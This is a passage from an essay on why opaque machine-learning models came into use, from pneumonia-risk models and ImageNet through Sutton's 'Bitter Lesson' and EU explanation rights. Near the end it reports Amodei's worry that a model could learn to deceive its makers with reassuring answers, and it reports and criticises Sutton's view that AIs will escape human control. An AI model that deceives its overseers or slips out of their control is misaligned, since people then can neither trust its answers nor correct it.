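Suppose that 5 of every 100 asthma patients in the records died, compared with 11 of every 100 patients overall, but that 20 of those asthma patients would have died without intensive care. The computer is given only the actual death rate. The test patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care, so a model that rates asthma patients as low-risk will score better than one that rates them as high-risk. Correcting the mistake would lower the model's score, so a shared test can't expose the error, and ranking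 models by score rewards it. Cox later described the general problem, which is that doctors would be using the prediction to change the conditions that had made it true.

The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. Caruana and colleagues say that the team could have fixed this, for example by retraining it without asthma patients. They decided against using it because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received especially good care, the network might recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression for use on patients instead. It had made the asthma mistake too, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

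This account comes from Caruana almost twenty years later, in a paper promoting a more readable kind of model. Cooper and colleagues don't mention asthma in their original summary, but say that some models would be easier to turn into printed guidelines. The two accounts are compatible, and other evidence suggests the team was right to worry. In a talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana reports that a newer model found similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. He believes the old network had learned those too, and nobody noticed at the time.

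The newer model adds up points of risk from a set of graphs. Most graphs cover one measurement and show how many points a patient receives for each value, and a few cover pairs of measurements. A patient with average risk has about a 10% chance of dying. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and one point raises that chance to about 23%. If a doctor sees that the graph for asthma slopes the wrong way, someone can redraw it.

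On the pneumonia data this model had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. On a much larger set of hospital records it scored 0.7833, almost the same as the best opaque model's 0.7835. Caruana and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence against a general conflict between accuracy and simplicity. But their larger model has more than 4,000 terms, so doctors would normally look only at those that matter most for a particular patient.

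The method also depends on each measurement meaning something on its own. A doctor can interpret a graph of risk against temperature, but nobody could learn anything from a graph of "probability of a cat" against the brightness of one pixel. Breiman's claim is more plausible for photographs and sound recordings than for medical tables.

Accuracy remained just as important to medical researchers despite the team's caution. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), a follow-up study with Cooper again as corresponding author, concludes that seeking the highest possible predictive performance is important.

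### The ImageNet result of 2012

Neural networks won their decisive victory in a contest to classify photographs. Each year from 2010 to 2017, researchers competed to classify pictures from ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Their programs had to choose among 1,000 categories and could make five guesses for each picture. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered neural networks that missed the right answer on 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next best team.

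That is 153 mistakes per thousand pictures instead of 262. Each network of the kind they used had about 60 million weights, too many for anyone to interpret one by one. But this didn't affect the score in the competition, and the losing programs weren't easy to explain either. Researchers in computer vision had never had a satisfactory theory of vision to give up, though they did lose some understanding of how their programs described a picture, because people had designed the earlier descriptions by hand.

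*Patterns, predictions, and actions* calls the competition a striking showcase for deep learning (neural networks with many layers). *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites Bernard Koch and David Peterson's view that support vector machines and several other methods declined rapidly after about 2014, partly because the tests suited deep learning. Its users could reliably raise their scores by making their networks larger. If scientists need a record score to publish in the best places, Koch and Peterson write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

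They are right to say "partly", because deep learning also improved speech recognition and translation for people who had never heard of ImageNet. But shared tests had changed since DARPA introduced them to get proof that the research it paid for worked. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) objects that the people who now decide how to test AI systems also build them and benefit when others adopt them.

### Do these researchers mention artificial life?

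Breiman, Liberman and the statisticians who replied to Breiman do not mention artificial life, Hillis or Kelly. Hoadley comes closest when he remarks that Fair, Isaac had begun to use genetic algorithms, a form of evolutionary computation, to sift through large sets of possible variables, but he treats them as just a useful tool.

This silence is only weak evidence, because technical authors rarely cite popular books, even those that influenced them. The dates are stronger evidence. Fair, Isaac was choosing formulas by their test results in the 1960s, Jelinek joined IBM in 1972, and DARPA started its speech competitions in 1986, a year before the first workshop on artificial life. The writers of the 1990s can't have started a practice already under way, although they may have made it more attractive to people who came later. Breiman attributed the change in statistics to the rapid development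 of the computer, which Hillis had also needed for his 65,536 sorting networks.

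## Does the "bitter lesson" say that understanding does not matter?

It doesn't, although many readers have taken it that way. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) tells AI researchers not to build their own ideas about thinking into their programs. That advice leaves researchers free to examine a program after training.

### The argument from cheap computing

Rich Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" starts from the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if they will always have the computers they have now. That is nearly true over a single project, so giving a program expert knowledge helps. But over a slightly longer period they get far more computing power, and general methods that can use it overtake programs that rely on expert knowledge.

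Suppose a set of expert rules helps a program as much as ten times the computing power would. If the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, a general method without the rules catches up in about five years and has a hundred times its original computing power after ten. A researcher with a two-year project should still write the rules.

This example assumes that the program with rules gains nothing from faster computers. Sutton grants that researchers could combine the two approaches. In practice, he says, time spent on one leaves less for the other, people become attached to their own approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

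He gives four examples. The last column below concerns opacity, which he doesn't discuss.

| Field | What researchers built in | What won | Could its makers explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | The special structure of the game | Deep search on special hardware | Largely, by tracing the positions it searched |
| Go | Human understanding of the game, to avoid searching | Search, plus learning from games against itself | Not the learned part |
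| Speech | Words, speech sounds, the vocal tract | Statistical models, later deep learning | The early models largely, the later ones not |
| Vision | Edges, simple solid shapes, hand-designed image features | Deep neural networks | No |

Sutton infers from these cases that built-in knowledge always helps at first, then stops helping and even gets in the way, until a breakthrough comes from search and learning on a larger scale. But the winning chess program was not opaque in the way a large neural network is. A researcher could accept everything Sutton says about computation and still prefer programs that people can explain.

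The chess example is also less clear than Sutton makes it. In rough notes on the essay, the scientist Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second but judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. One feature, which was critically important in the second game of the match, gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own pawn if that pawn might capture an enemy pawn. Sutton had already written in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) that Deep Blue relied on a scoring function that people had tuned and that it couldn't assess for itself.

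AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, is a better example for Sutton because it learned chess from the rules alone. Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He mainly objects that Sutton says general methods win "ultimately" without saying whether that means five years or a hundred. He also notes that people still write operating systems by hand, and that better algorithms have done far more than faster computers to help factor large numbers.

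### Designing from a theory and looking inside

Sutton's second lesson is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He argues that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, and build in only the methods that let a machine discover such things.

Readers of Sutton's essay easily merge the two halves of the precept, not to design from understanding and not to study the result. Suppose engineers want a robot to fold laundry. If they follow Sutton, they will let it practise instead of giving it a theory of cloth. If it later tears silk shirts, they can still examine its inner workings to find out why, and nothing in the essay suggests that this would be a waste of time.

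Sutton's advice to stop looking for "simple ways to think about the contents of minds" comes close to discouraging attempts to understand minds. Read alone, it would apply to interpretability research too. But he then says that these contents are not what should be "built in", so he is discussing design. He ends by complaining that building in our discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery works, which he evidently wants to understand.

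His premise could still be a problem for interpretability, because anything a model learns that is irredeemably complex would be hard to study, whether or not anyone advised against studying it. But OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit shows that at least some of what models learn is simple enough to explain.

Sutton's 2016 note *The Definition of Intelligence* also allows that understanding a system's mechanism can be useful. He says a system has a goal if an observer understands it better through its outcomes than its mechanisms. A homeowner only needs to know that a thermostat keeps the room at a steady temperature, but whoever repairs it has to know how it works. He adds that someone who wrote a chess program may be able to predict, control and beat it by understanding its mechanism.

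Of the four claims about opacity, Sutton asserts something like the fact, but about minds in general rather than any particular machine. He doesn't discuss permission, and he accepts only the half of the precept that concerns design. He doesn't praise opacity either; he admires general methods because they make use of more computation.

Sutton objects to giving a machine our conclusions about the world, but a theory of how animals learn could still help someone design a better learning method. His own learning methods have close ties to psychology. KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) therefore went too far when it took the essay to imply that insights from neuroscience, mathematics and psychology are useless for progress in AI.

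### What Sutton shares with Hillis and Kelly

Sutton agrees with Hillis and Kelly that minds are too complicated to engineer piece by piece. Hillis's reason was that the brain doesn't divide neatly into parts, while Sutton's is that a mind has to reflect an endlessly complicated world. A machine could therefore have a simple design and very complicated contents, much as a camera is simpler than the scenes it photographs.

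Sutton is therefore much keener on design than they were. In *Creating Human-level AI*, his slides with data up to 2014, he already tells the four histories and recommends "meta-design", in which people design general principles and leave the rest to computation and data. He also says design can escape dead ends, make large advances and try things much faster than biology. Hillis hoped for nearly the opposite, that evolution would continue where engineering stopped.

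The slides divide history into an age of replicators, such as plants and animals, and a coming age of designed things. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that people can have children without understanding how intelligence works, but that they will understand the intelligence they design. Sutton looks forward to this shift towards design, whereas Kelly had wanted to grow machines rather than make them.

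But we can understand how a machine learns without understanding what it has learned. The rule for gradient descent fits on one line, yet the language models it produces are opaque. Sutton's designed minds could be just as opaque.

Sutton is closer to Kelly on control. In his slides, he predicts that AIs won't all be under our control and advises people to lose their "sense of entitlement". When Patel worried about giving so much power to "entities we don't fully understand", Sutton replied that most people have little influence over governments or atomic bombs anyway. This is a weak answer, because people who already lack control over one danger have more reason to object to another.

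The essay's tone is nothing like that of Kelly, who had presented letting go as an adventure. Sutton describes dismayed chess researchers who "were not good losers" and decades of work that he calls a colossal waste of time. The losing researchers were the bitter ones, however. Sutton told Patel that he had always rooted for simple general principles and found their victories gratifying.

### Where the argument came from

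Sutton's best-known contribution to reinforcement learning is temporal-difference learning, which lets a program learn before it knows how things will end. Suppose a chess program puts its chance of winning at 50%, captures a rook and now puts it at 70%. The computer treats the rise as a sign that the first estimate was too low, and corrects it part of the way:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (later estimate − old estimate)

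With a step size of 0.1, the old estimate rises from 50% to 52%. The increase also reinforces the move that captured the rook. Sutton's approach to chess is a small example of the bitter lesson, because no expert has to tell the program that rooks are valuable, so it can keep improving for as long as someone pays for more games.

Sutton was already arguing in November 2001 that people shouldn't have to manage what a machine knows. In *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, Sutton (2001) says that a program which depends on manual tuning can't grow beyond "what can be held in the heads of a few programmers". Three days later he proposed a remedy, the "verification principle", which is that an AI system can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. A robot that merely recognises chairs depends on people to correct it, but one that can try to sit down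 and measure its success can correct its own idea of a chair.

These notes come closer than the 2019 essay to allowing for machines that no one understands, because people who no longer check a machine's knowledge have less need to understand it. But a machine can check only what someone has given it a test for. The robot might learn that a glass coffee table is a good chair, because the table would pass its test until the glass broke.

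The argument from computing power is older and owes much to the roboticist Hans Moravec. Sutton's slides reproduce a chart that Moravec drew in 1998 to show how much computation $1,000 would buy. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, writes that the growth of computing power sets the pace for the arrival of intelligent machines. He estimated the power needed as follows:

1. Programs that detect edges and motion about as well as the human retina need roughly 1,000 MIPS, or a billion instructions a second.
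2. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina.
3. So a computer would need about 100 million MIPS to do the brain's work.

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec adds that personal computers in 1999 were about a million times too weak. A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings, or 20 years at one doubling a year and 30 years at one every 18 months, so he expected cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s. He assumed, without being able to test it, that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina.

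Moravec had circulated an early version, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote a sceptical reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He thought that good enough programs might achieve it on existing computers, but he conceded that the shortest path might well include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted. Both men were partly right, since the later successes needed new methods as well as faster machines.

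Few of these sources have a link to artificial life. Sutton mentions genetic algorithms in 2001, but only as one of several search methods that check their own results. In his slides, they come last among the approaches he "should also mention". He describes purposeful behaviour as "variation and selective survival", but traces the idea to the psychologist William James, who in 1890 contrasted a trapped air bubble with a frog that keeps trying new ways out.

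Moravec is the closest link between Sutton and the enthusiasm for evolved machines. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) compares the progress of robots to the evolution of animals, and the Ars Electronica festival also printed it in its catalogue that year. Moravec contributed a chapter to the proceedings of Langton's first workshop as well. But what Sutton demonstrably took from him was a chart of computer prices. This fits a common cause, cheap computing, better than it fits a debt to the idea of evolved machines.

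### Brooks's "better lesson"

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had been a leading figure in the movement that Kelly celebrated. In 1989 he co-wrote a paper, "Fast, Cheap and Out of Control", on sending swarms of small robots into space. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots without a central plan, whose intelligence emerges from simple parts that interact with one another and with the world. Brooks admits that it is sometimes hard to trace an action to one place in such a robot.

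One might expect him to welcome Sutton's essay. Six days after it appeared, Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*, rejected it on several grounds:

- *People still build knowledge in.* The networks that won in vision have a structure, called convolution, that lets them recognise an object anywhere in a picture. Humans designed it.
- *Networks suffer where knowledge is missing.* One network took a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit. People know that stop signs are red, but the network couldn't work out an object's real colour from the pixels.
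- *The human work has moved.* Someone has to design each network and its training, and to collect and label millions of examples.
- *The method is expensive.* People often learn from a handful of examples. Large networks need so many that only rich companies can afford the training.
- *Computers are improving more slowly.* They also use too much power. A self-driving car needs about 2,500 watts for computation, a brain about 20.
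- *Special chips are no escape.* They save power, but people have to design them around a particular kind of network.

Brooks concludes that researchers should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity. He objects that people underrate the work that goes into trained networks, but none of his arguments concerns whether anyone understands them. His position is consistent with how he built his robots, since he let their behaviour emerge but designed their parts by hand.

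Convolution shows how a little knowledge can greatly reduce the number of weights a network has to learn. A network that looks for a 5-by-5-pixel pattern at 10,000 places in a picture would need 250,000 weights if it learned a separate detector for each place. With convolution, it uses the same 25 weights everywhere. Convolution builds in a simple symmetry, that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. This is a problem for Sutton's second lesson, which lists symmetries among the things too complex to build in. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in particle physics are almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable when researchers build the symmetries in.

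The best answer to Brooks is that he treats all human ingenuity alike. A fact about stop signs helps only with recognising them, whereas convolution helps with cats, tumours and road signs, and keeps helping as computers get faster. Sutton acknowledged in his essay that convolution is one of the few notions modern vision networks keep. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he said, "You need fancy algorithms", provided they can use more computation.

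This answer doesn't resolve Brooks's objection about cost. He was also right that his opponents had no guarantee that computing would keep getting cheaper, though he may have been too quick to expect the trend to end. In 1991 he wrote that the speed of single processors would soon stop growing exponentially, and that researchers were therefore turning to parallel machines. Nielsen expected computing power per dollar to grow perhaps another millionfold over a few decades, though more slowly than before.

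### How the essay came to defend language models

A large language model fits the first lesson well. Its makers don't give it rules of grammar. They use one general procedure, training it to predict the next piece of a text, and improve it with more text and computation. Nielsen quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who described OpenAI as betting that simple methods would become powerful at a large enough scale. Nielsen comments that OpenAI was taking the bitter lesson very seriously. His comment shows that the essay gave people a name for the strategy, but not that it led OpenAI to adopt it.

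By 2025 people commonly linked the essay to large language models. Cook, who wrote *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI* (2025), came to it through articles that tied it to GPT-4 and Grok 3. Patel told Sutton that people had used the essay to justify making language models larger. Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital called it "the bible of the field" and said that "bitter lesson pilled" might be the phrase she heard most in meetings.

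Sutton was less sure that language models were a case of the bitter lesson. He told Patel that they use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge, because people wrote the text. Brooks made a similar point in 2019, saying that researchers put knowledge into training data instead of into programs. Sutton expects the supply of text to run short and systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. If so, language models would be another example of a method that relied on built-in human knowledge and was overtaken.

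Patel objected that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Developers had already applied reinforcement learning to such models, and one had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because the rules are known, whereas a machine has to discover how the physical world behaves. He agreed that researchers can start with human knowledge but said that in practice they have always got locked into it. That is a generalisation from past cases, and he told Patel that the bitter lesson is only "an empirical observation" about the past 70 years, which needn't hold for the next 70.

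He also complained that language models are "so uncontrolled, so unknown" that they are not a good way to do science. He meant that nobody knows exactly what information they have taken in, so a correct answer may not show that a model can handle new problems. He plainly regards this ignorance of the training data as a fault, though it is not opacity in the strict sense.

In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that language models were both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. He called them "an amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language, which he estimated to be 20% or a quarter of intelligence. Oak Lab, the company he founded with his former student Khurram Javed, hopes to build a trillion-weight system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, the figure Brooks had cited in arguing against him. Javed admits this is impossible with current technology.

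Sutton's main objection to language models returns to a question from his 2001 notes, which is what keeps a system's knowledge correct. He said that people correct a language model's knowledge during the last stages of training and then freeze the weights. Javed acknowledged that the software company Cursor updates some of its models from users' behaviour, but only in large batches. By Sutton's standard, a frozen model has the same weakness as the hand-built databases he criticised in 2001, because people have to notice and fix the mistakes that appear when the world changes.

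## How did using models that no one understands become normal?

Companies put models that no one understood into products because the models worked. The institutions that might have objected mostly asked for tests, documents and some explanation of individual decisions, all of which a company can supply without understanding its model. None of this required persuading anyone that understanding was unimportant, and many people who built the models said it mattered a great deal.

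### Products before explanations

After neural networks won the ImageNet contest in 2012, they spread quickly into ordinary software. Chris Olah, a Google researcher who had spent several years trying to find out how they make decisions, wrote on Google's blog that the company was using them in its technology (*Understanding the inner workings of neural networks*, 2018). The networks recognised images far more accurately than any program that people wrote directly. But Olah said that "we don't really know how exactly they decide" whether a dog is a retriever, a beagle or a German shepherd. Google evidently didn't expect this admission to put anyone off, since it published the post itself.

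Mistakes in photo search are easy to see and do little harm. Someone who searches her photographs for beagles and gets a German shepherd can ignore the result without knowing what went wrong. This probably made it easy to accept opaque programs in such products.

Users can't always check so easily. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from the company BreezoMeter, whose machine-learning model rated dangerously bad air as ideal for outdoor activities. People could see the ash on their cars, but a patient whose scan a program has misread may notice nothing wrong for months. Yet *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, an article from 2021, reports that a substantial proportion of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved used models that nobody could interpret. It suggests that developers may have chosen these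 models because they seemed to perform better on images and genetic data.

### The alchemy dispute

Some researchers were uneasy about how poorly they understood even their own training methods. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google accepted a prize at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for an older paper he wrote with Ben Recht. Synced (2017) reports that he told the audience, "Machine learning has become alchemy." Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) summarises the speech as saying that researchers were relying on more and more tricks that worked well in practice but that they understood very poorly.

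Alchemists made real discoveries too. The blog's author, who teaches cryptography, often compares its early history to alchemy, and the comparison helps explain Rahimi's worry. A cipher may resist every attack for years, but if its inventor can't say why it is secure, its users can't tell whether the next attack will succeed.

Yann LeCun, who worked at Facebook and had helped to develop neural networks, found the speech insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventors usually get ahead of theorists. People had telescopes before a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He thought this happens because theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it has become important in practice.

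LeCun also thought that Rahimi's attitude had done damage before. He said that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, in favour of methods with better proofs, because there was no mathematical guarantee that training would succeed. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. But better proofs can't have been the only reason for the switch, because Breiman had observed by 2001 that support vector machines, one of those methods, were also getting better results.

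His engineering examples aren't quite examples of opacity. James Watt had no theory of heat, but he knew what each part of his steam engine did. Rahimi, too, was complaining about a lack of theory, in his case a theory of why training tricks work. Even with that theory, mathematicians might still be unable to explain why a particular network had classified a dog as a beagle.

LeCun and Rahimi disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. LeCun called understanding "a good thing" and told Rahimi to work on the theory himself if he was unhappy with it. He accepted using the methods in the meantime, but rejected the idea that nobody should try to understand them.

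### Explaining a model after the fact

Where people wanted reasons, researchers offered tools to explain an opaque model after it had been trained. One common method is to train a second, simpler model to imitate the first. Another, used for images, is to make a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the model's answer.

DARPA, which had made shared tests normal in speech research, now funded a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence. Its call for proposals included a chart that showed more accurate methods as harder to explain. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, pointed out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that the chart was not based on data and its axes had no units. She thought it showed a "blind belief" in a trade-off that often doesn't exist.

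She had several objections to explaining models after the fact:

- An explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. One that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong about a tenth of the cases, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them.
- Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose a program predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. An imitation that uses race might match its predictions closely, and would then "explain" them by something the program never considered.
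- Many explanations leave out too much. In one of her examples, a saliency map showing why a picture might contain a Siberian husky looks almost the same as one showing why it might contain a flute.

Her alternative was to build models that people can read from the start. She compared COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use in parole and bail decisions, with a model that a computer had learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The whole of the second model, which predicts whether somebody will be arrested within two years, is this:

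1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It was about as accurate on the Florida records as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Longer forms are more likely to contain errors. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, the chance that all 130 are right is 0.99^130, or about 27%, so nearly three in four forms contain at least one mistake.

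The computer found the short list by looking for the lowest total of

share of wrong predictions + *λ* × number of rules

where *λ* is the price of an extra rule. With *λ* at 0.01, another rule has to reduce the errors by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. A list with three rules that is wrong 34% of the time would cost 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A list with ten rules that is wrong 31% of the time would cost 0.41, so the computer would choose the shorter one. Searching every possible list this way would take impossibly long, and the programmers needed special theorems to rule out most of them.

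COMPAS makes a good case against needless complexity, but it isn't strictly opaque, since experts designed it and Rudin herself says that people could interpret it if the company published it. Her work for the New York electricity grid is more relevant. She and her colleagues were trying to predict failures from messy records, some dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by 1% at most. The team gained much more by reading its models, noticing what was wrong with the data and correcting it. The pneumonia researchers had similarly found the error about asthma because they could read one of their models.

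Both examples use data in tables. Rudin admits that deep learning has a large advantage with images, though she thinks researchers can make even image models partly interpretable. She proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an opaque model if a readable one performs just as well. A milder version would only require companies to report how well readable models do on the same task. Neither rule would affect large language models much, because nobody has a readable program that can hold a conversation as well as they do.

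She also gives a commercial reason why opaque models persist. A company can charge for every prediction from a secret model, but it could hardly charge for three rules that anyone could copy. The company also may not suffer when a prediction is wrong, even though a typing error can keep a prisoner in jail for years longer.

The explanation tools still have defenders. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that they only approximate a model's reasoning but argues that an approximation can help doctors use the model well and justify their decisions. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) also reply to the critics in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. One of Rudin's own cases supports the defenders. A network for reading X-rays had learned to look for the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. Rudin says that even an after-the-fact explanation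 would have exposed this. Such tools seem better at giving people reasons to distrust a model than reasons to trust it.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

For a time, the European Union seemed to have banned unexplained algorithmic decisions. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), due to apply from 2018, would effectively let people demand an explanation of any decision an algorithm made about them.

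Other scholars disputed this. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) found only a right to be informed, which requires giving people limited information about the "logic involved". In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) replied that meaningful information about the logic of a decision is an explanation, even if it is called something else.

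In February 2025 the EU's highest court largely sided with the second view. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as too poor. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data the firm had used and how, explained clearly enough that the customer could challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. If the firm claims that the details are a trade secret, it has to show them to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

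The court also suggested that the firm could tell people to what extent different data would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes similar explanations. Suppose a program refuses a loan to someone who owes €5,000. The bank runs it again with a debt of €4,500, then €4,000, and the program approves the loan at €4,000. The bank can tell the applicant that €1,000 less debt would have been enough, even if nobody at the bank knows how the program works.

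That helps the applicant, who knows what to change and can object if the figure for the debt was wrong, but the model is still as opaque as before. The ruling may require more, since the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". An opaque model can pass if later courts accept a list of the data that made a difference, but many neural networks will fail if courts require the steps by which the model combined those data.

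The EU's AI Act adds its own right to an explanation for people affected by certain high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 86* summarises it as a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the organisation using the system. But the text of the article, reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, requires an explanation of the "role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. A bank might satisfy it by saying that a program produced a low score, that an official relied on the score, and that the applicant's debts counted heavily. According to AlgoSoc, a research group that studies automated decisions, legislators added this right with little discussion while they argued about other matters. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for guidelines that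 would make companies offer explanations without being asked.

Governments in the EU have meanwhile been trying to loosen the data rules. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, argues that the European Commission's proposal would make automated decisions easier to justify, because a company could design a service around them and then call them necessary for that service. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that on 21 October 2026 the member states approved their version, which would make it generally lawful to use personal data for AI. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* adds that this version would simplify the duty to inform people in some low-risk situations. The European Parliament still has to agree before any of the changes are final.

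### Are opaque models like unexplained drugs?

The best argument for opaque models in medicine is that doctors already use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and nobody fully understands why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. Relying on an explanation can also do harm. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed taking out more tissue would stop the disease from returning. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

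On this view, a patient should care whether a treatment works, and a hospital will miss diseases it could have found if it rejects the more accurate of two programs because it can't explain how that program works. The comparison with drugs is stronger than Hillis's comparison of evolved software with human pilots, because evidence from tests is often the only reason people have to trust a drug.

But developers don't usually test models the way researchers test drugs. In a clinical trial, researchers divide patients into groups at random, give only one group the drug, and count how many in each group recover or die. Since chance alone decided who received the drug, any large difference between the groups is probably due to it. Developers usually check only whether a model can predict outcomes in records they held back from training, which doesn't show what would happen to patients if doctors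 followed the model's advice.

A trial could have exposed the pneumonia models' mistake about asthma, because some patients they rated as low-risk would have gone home and died.

Researchers can run randomised trials of models too, and careful defenders of opaque models ask for them. Even then, an average can hide a great deal. Imagine a trial with 1,000 pneumonia patients in each group, 100 of whom have asthma. The model wrongly sends asthma patients home but helps doctors to spot danger in others:

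| Patients | Deaths with usual care | Deaths with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with asthma | 5 | 20 |
| 900 without asthma | 105 | 85 |
| All 1,000 | 110 | 105 |

The model saves five lives overall and kills fifteen people with asthma. Anyone who looked only at the totals would approve it.

Drug trials can hide the same problem, but knowledge of the body tells researchers where to look. If the kidneys remove a drug from the blood, doctors will watch patients with kidney disease closely. With an opaque model, researchers have much less idea which of a hundred possible groups of patients to check. They also know less about when the results will stop applying. Although a pill contains the same substance in every hospital, a model may fail when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine.

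The argument from drugs therefore supports permitting a model that has been through a proper trial for a particular use. It does not support the precept, since scientists kept trying to find out how aspirin works, and what they learned also explained why small doses help to prevent blood clots. The comparison is least helpful for the models that most people use, because a trial tests a drug for a stated illness and dose, while people ask the same chatbot about rashes, tax returns and divorce.

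### "Grown" in the 1990s and in 2025

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei writes that today's AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to Olah, his co-founder at Anthropic. It is close to Kelly's "We can grow rather than make them". In a footnote, Amodei compares the design of the network and the choice of data to the water, sunlight and trellis that a gardener gives a plant. The gardener decides roughly where the plant will grow but can't predict or easily explain its exact shape. His other examples of things that people understand in principle but not in detail include economies, snowflakes and cellular automata. Kelly, Hillis or Langton had used each of these as an example.

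But Amodei titles his discussion of this "The Dangers of Ignorance". If nobody knows how a model works, nobody can reliably predict what it will do. A model might learn to deceive people, and its makers couldn't find out by asking it, because a deceptive model would give reassuring answers. They also can't be sure of finding every way a user could trick it into giving out dangerous information.

Kelly had reported a similar warning from Kauffman about evolved systems but still recommended letting go of control. Amodei thinks the problem makes it urgent to look inside the models.

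Olah had objected for years that no one understood these models. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him for its podcast, reports that he finds this "absurd and unacceptable". In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a summary of the same interview, he says that if an alien organism landed on Earth and could do what these models do, everybody would rush to find out how. Unlike Kelly, he thinks people should be more eager to understand a machine when it is marvellous.

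Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, also use the metaphor in "Grown, Not Crafted", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's title is their conclusion, where "it" is an AI much more intelligent than people.

By the four claims about opacity, the main participants since 2017 compare as follows:

| | Fact | Permission | Precept | Praise |
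|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Yes, about why the methods work | Yes | No; use the methods and work on the theory | No |
| Rudin | Yes, about deep learning | Not for high-stakes decisions if a readable model does as well | No; build models that people can read | No |
| Amodei | Yes | Yes for today's models, with great reluctance for far more powerful ones | No; study them urgently | No; he calls the ignorance dangerous |
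| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | No for AI that surpasses people | No | No |

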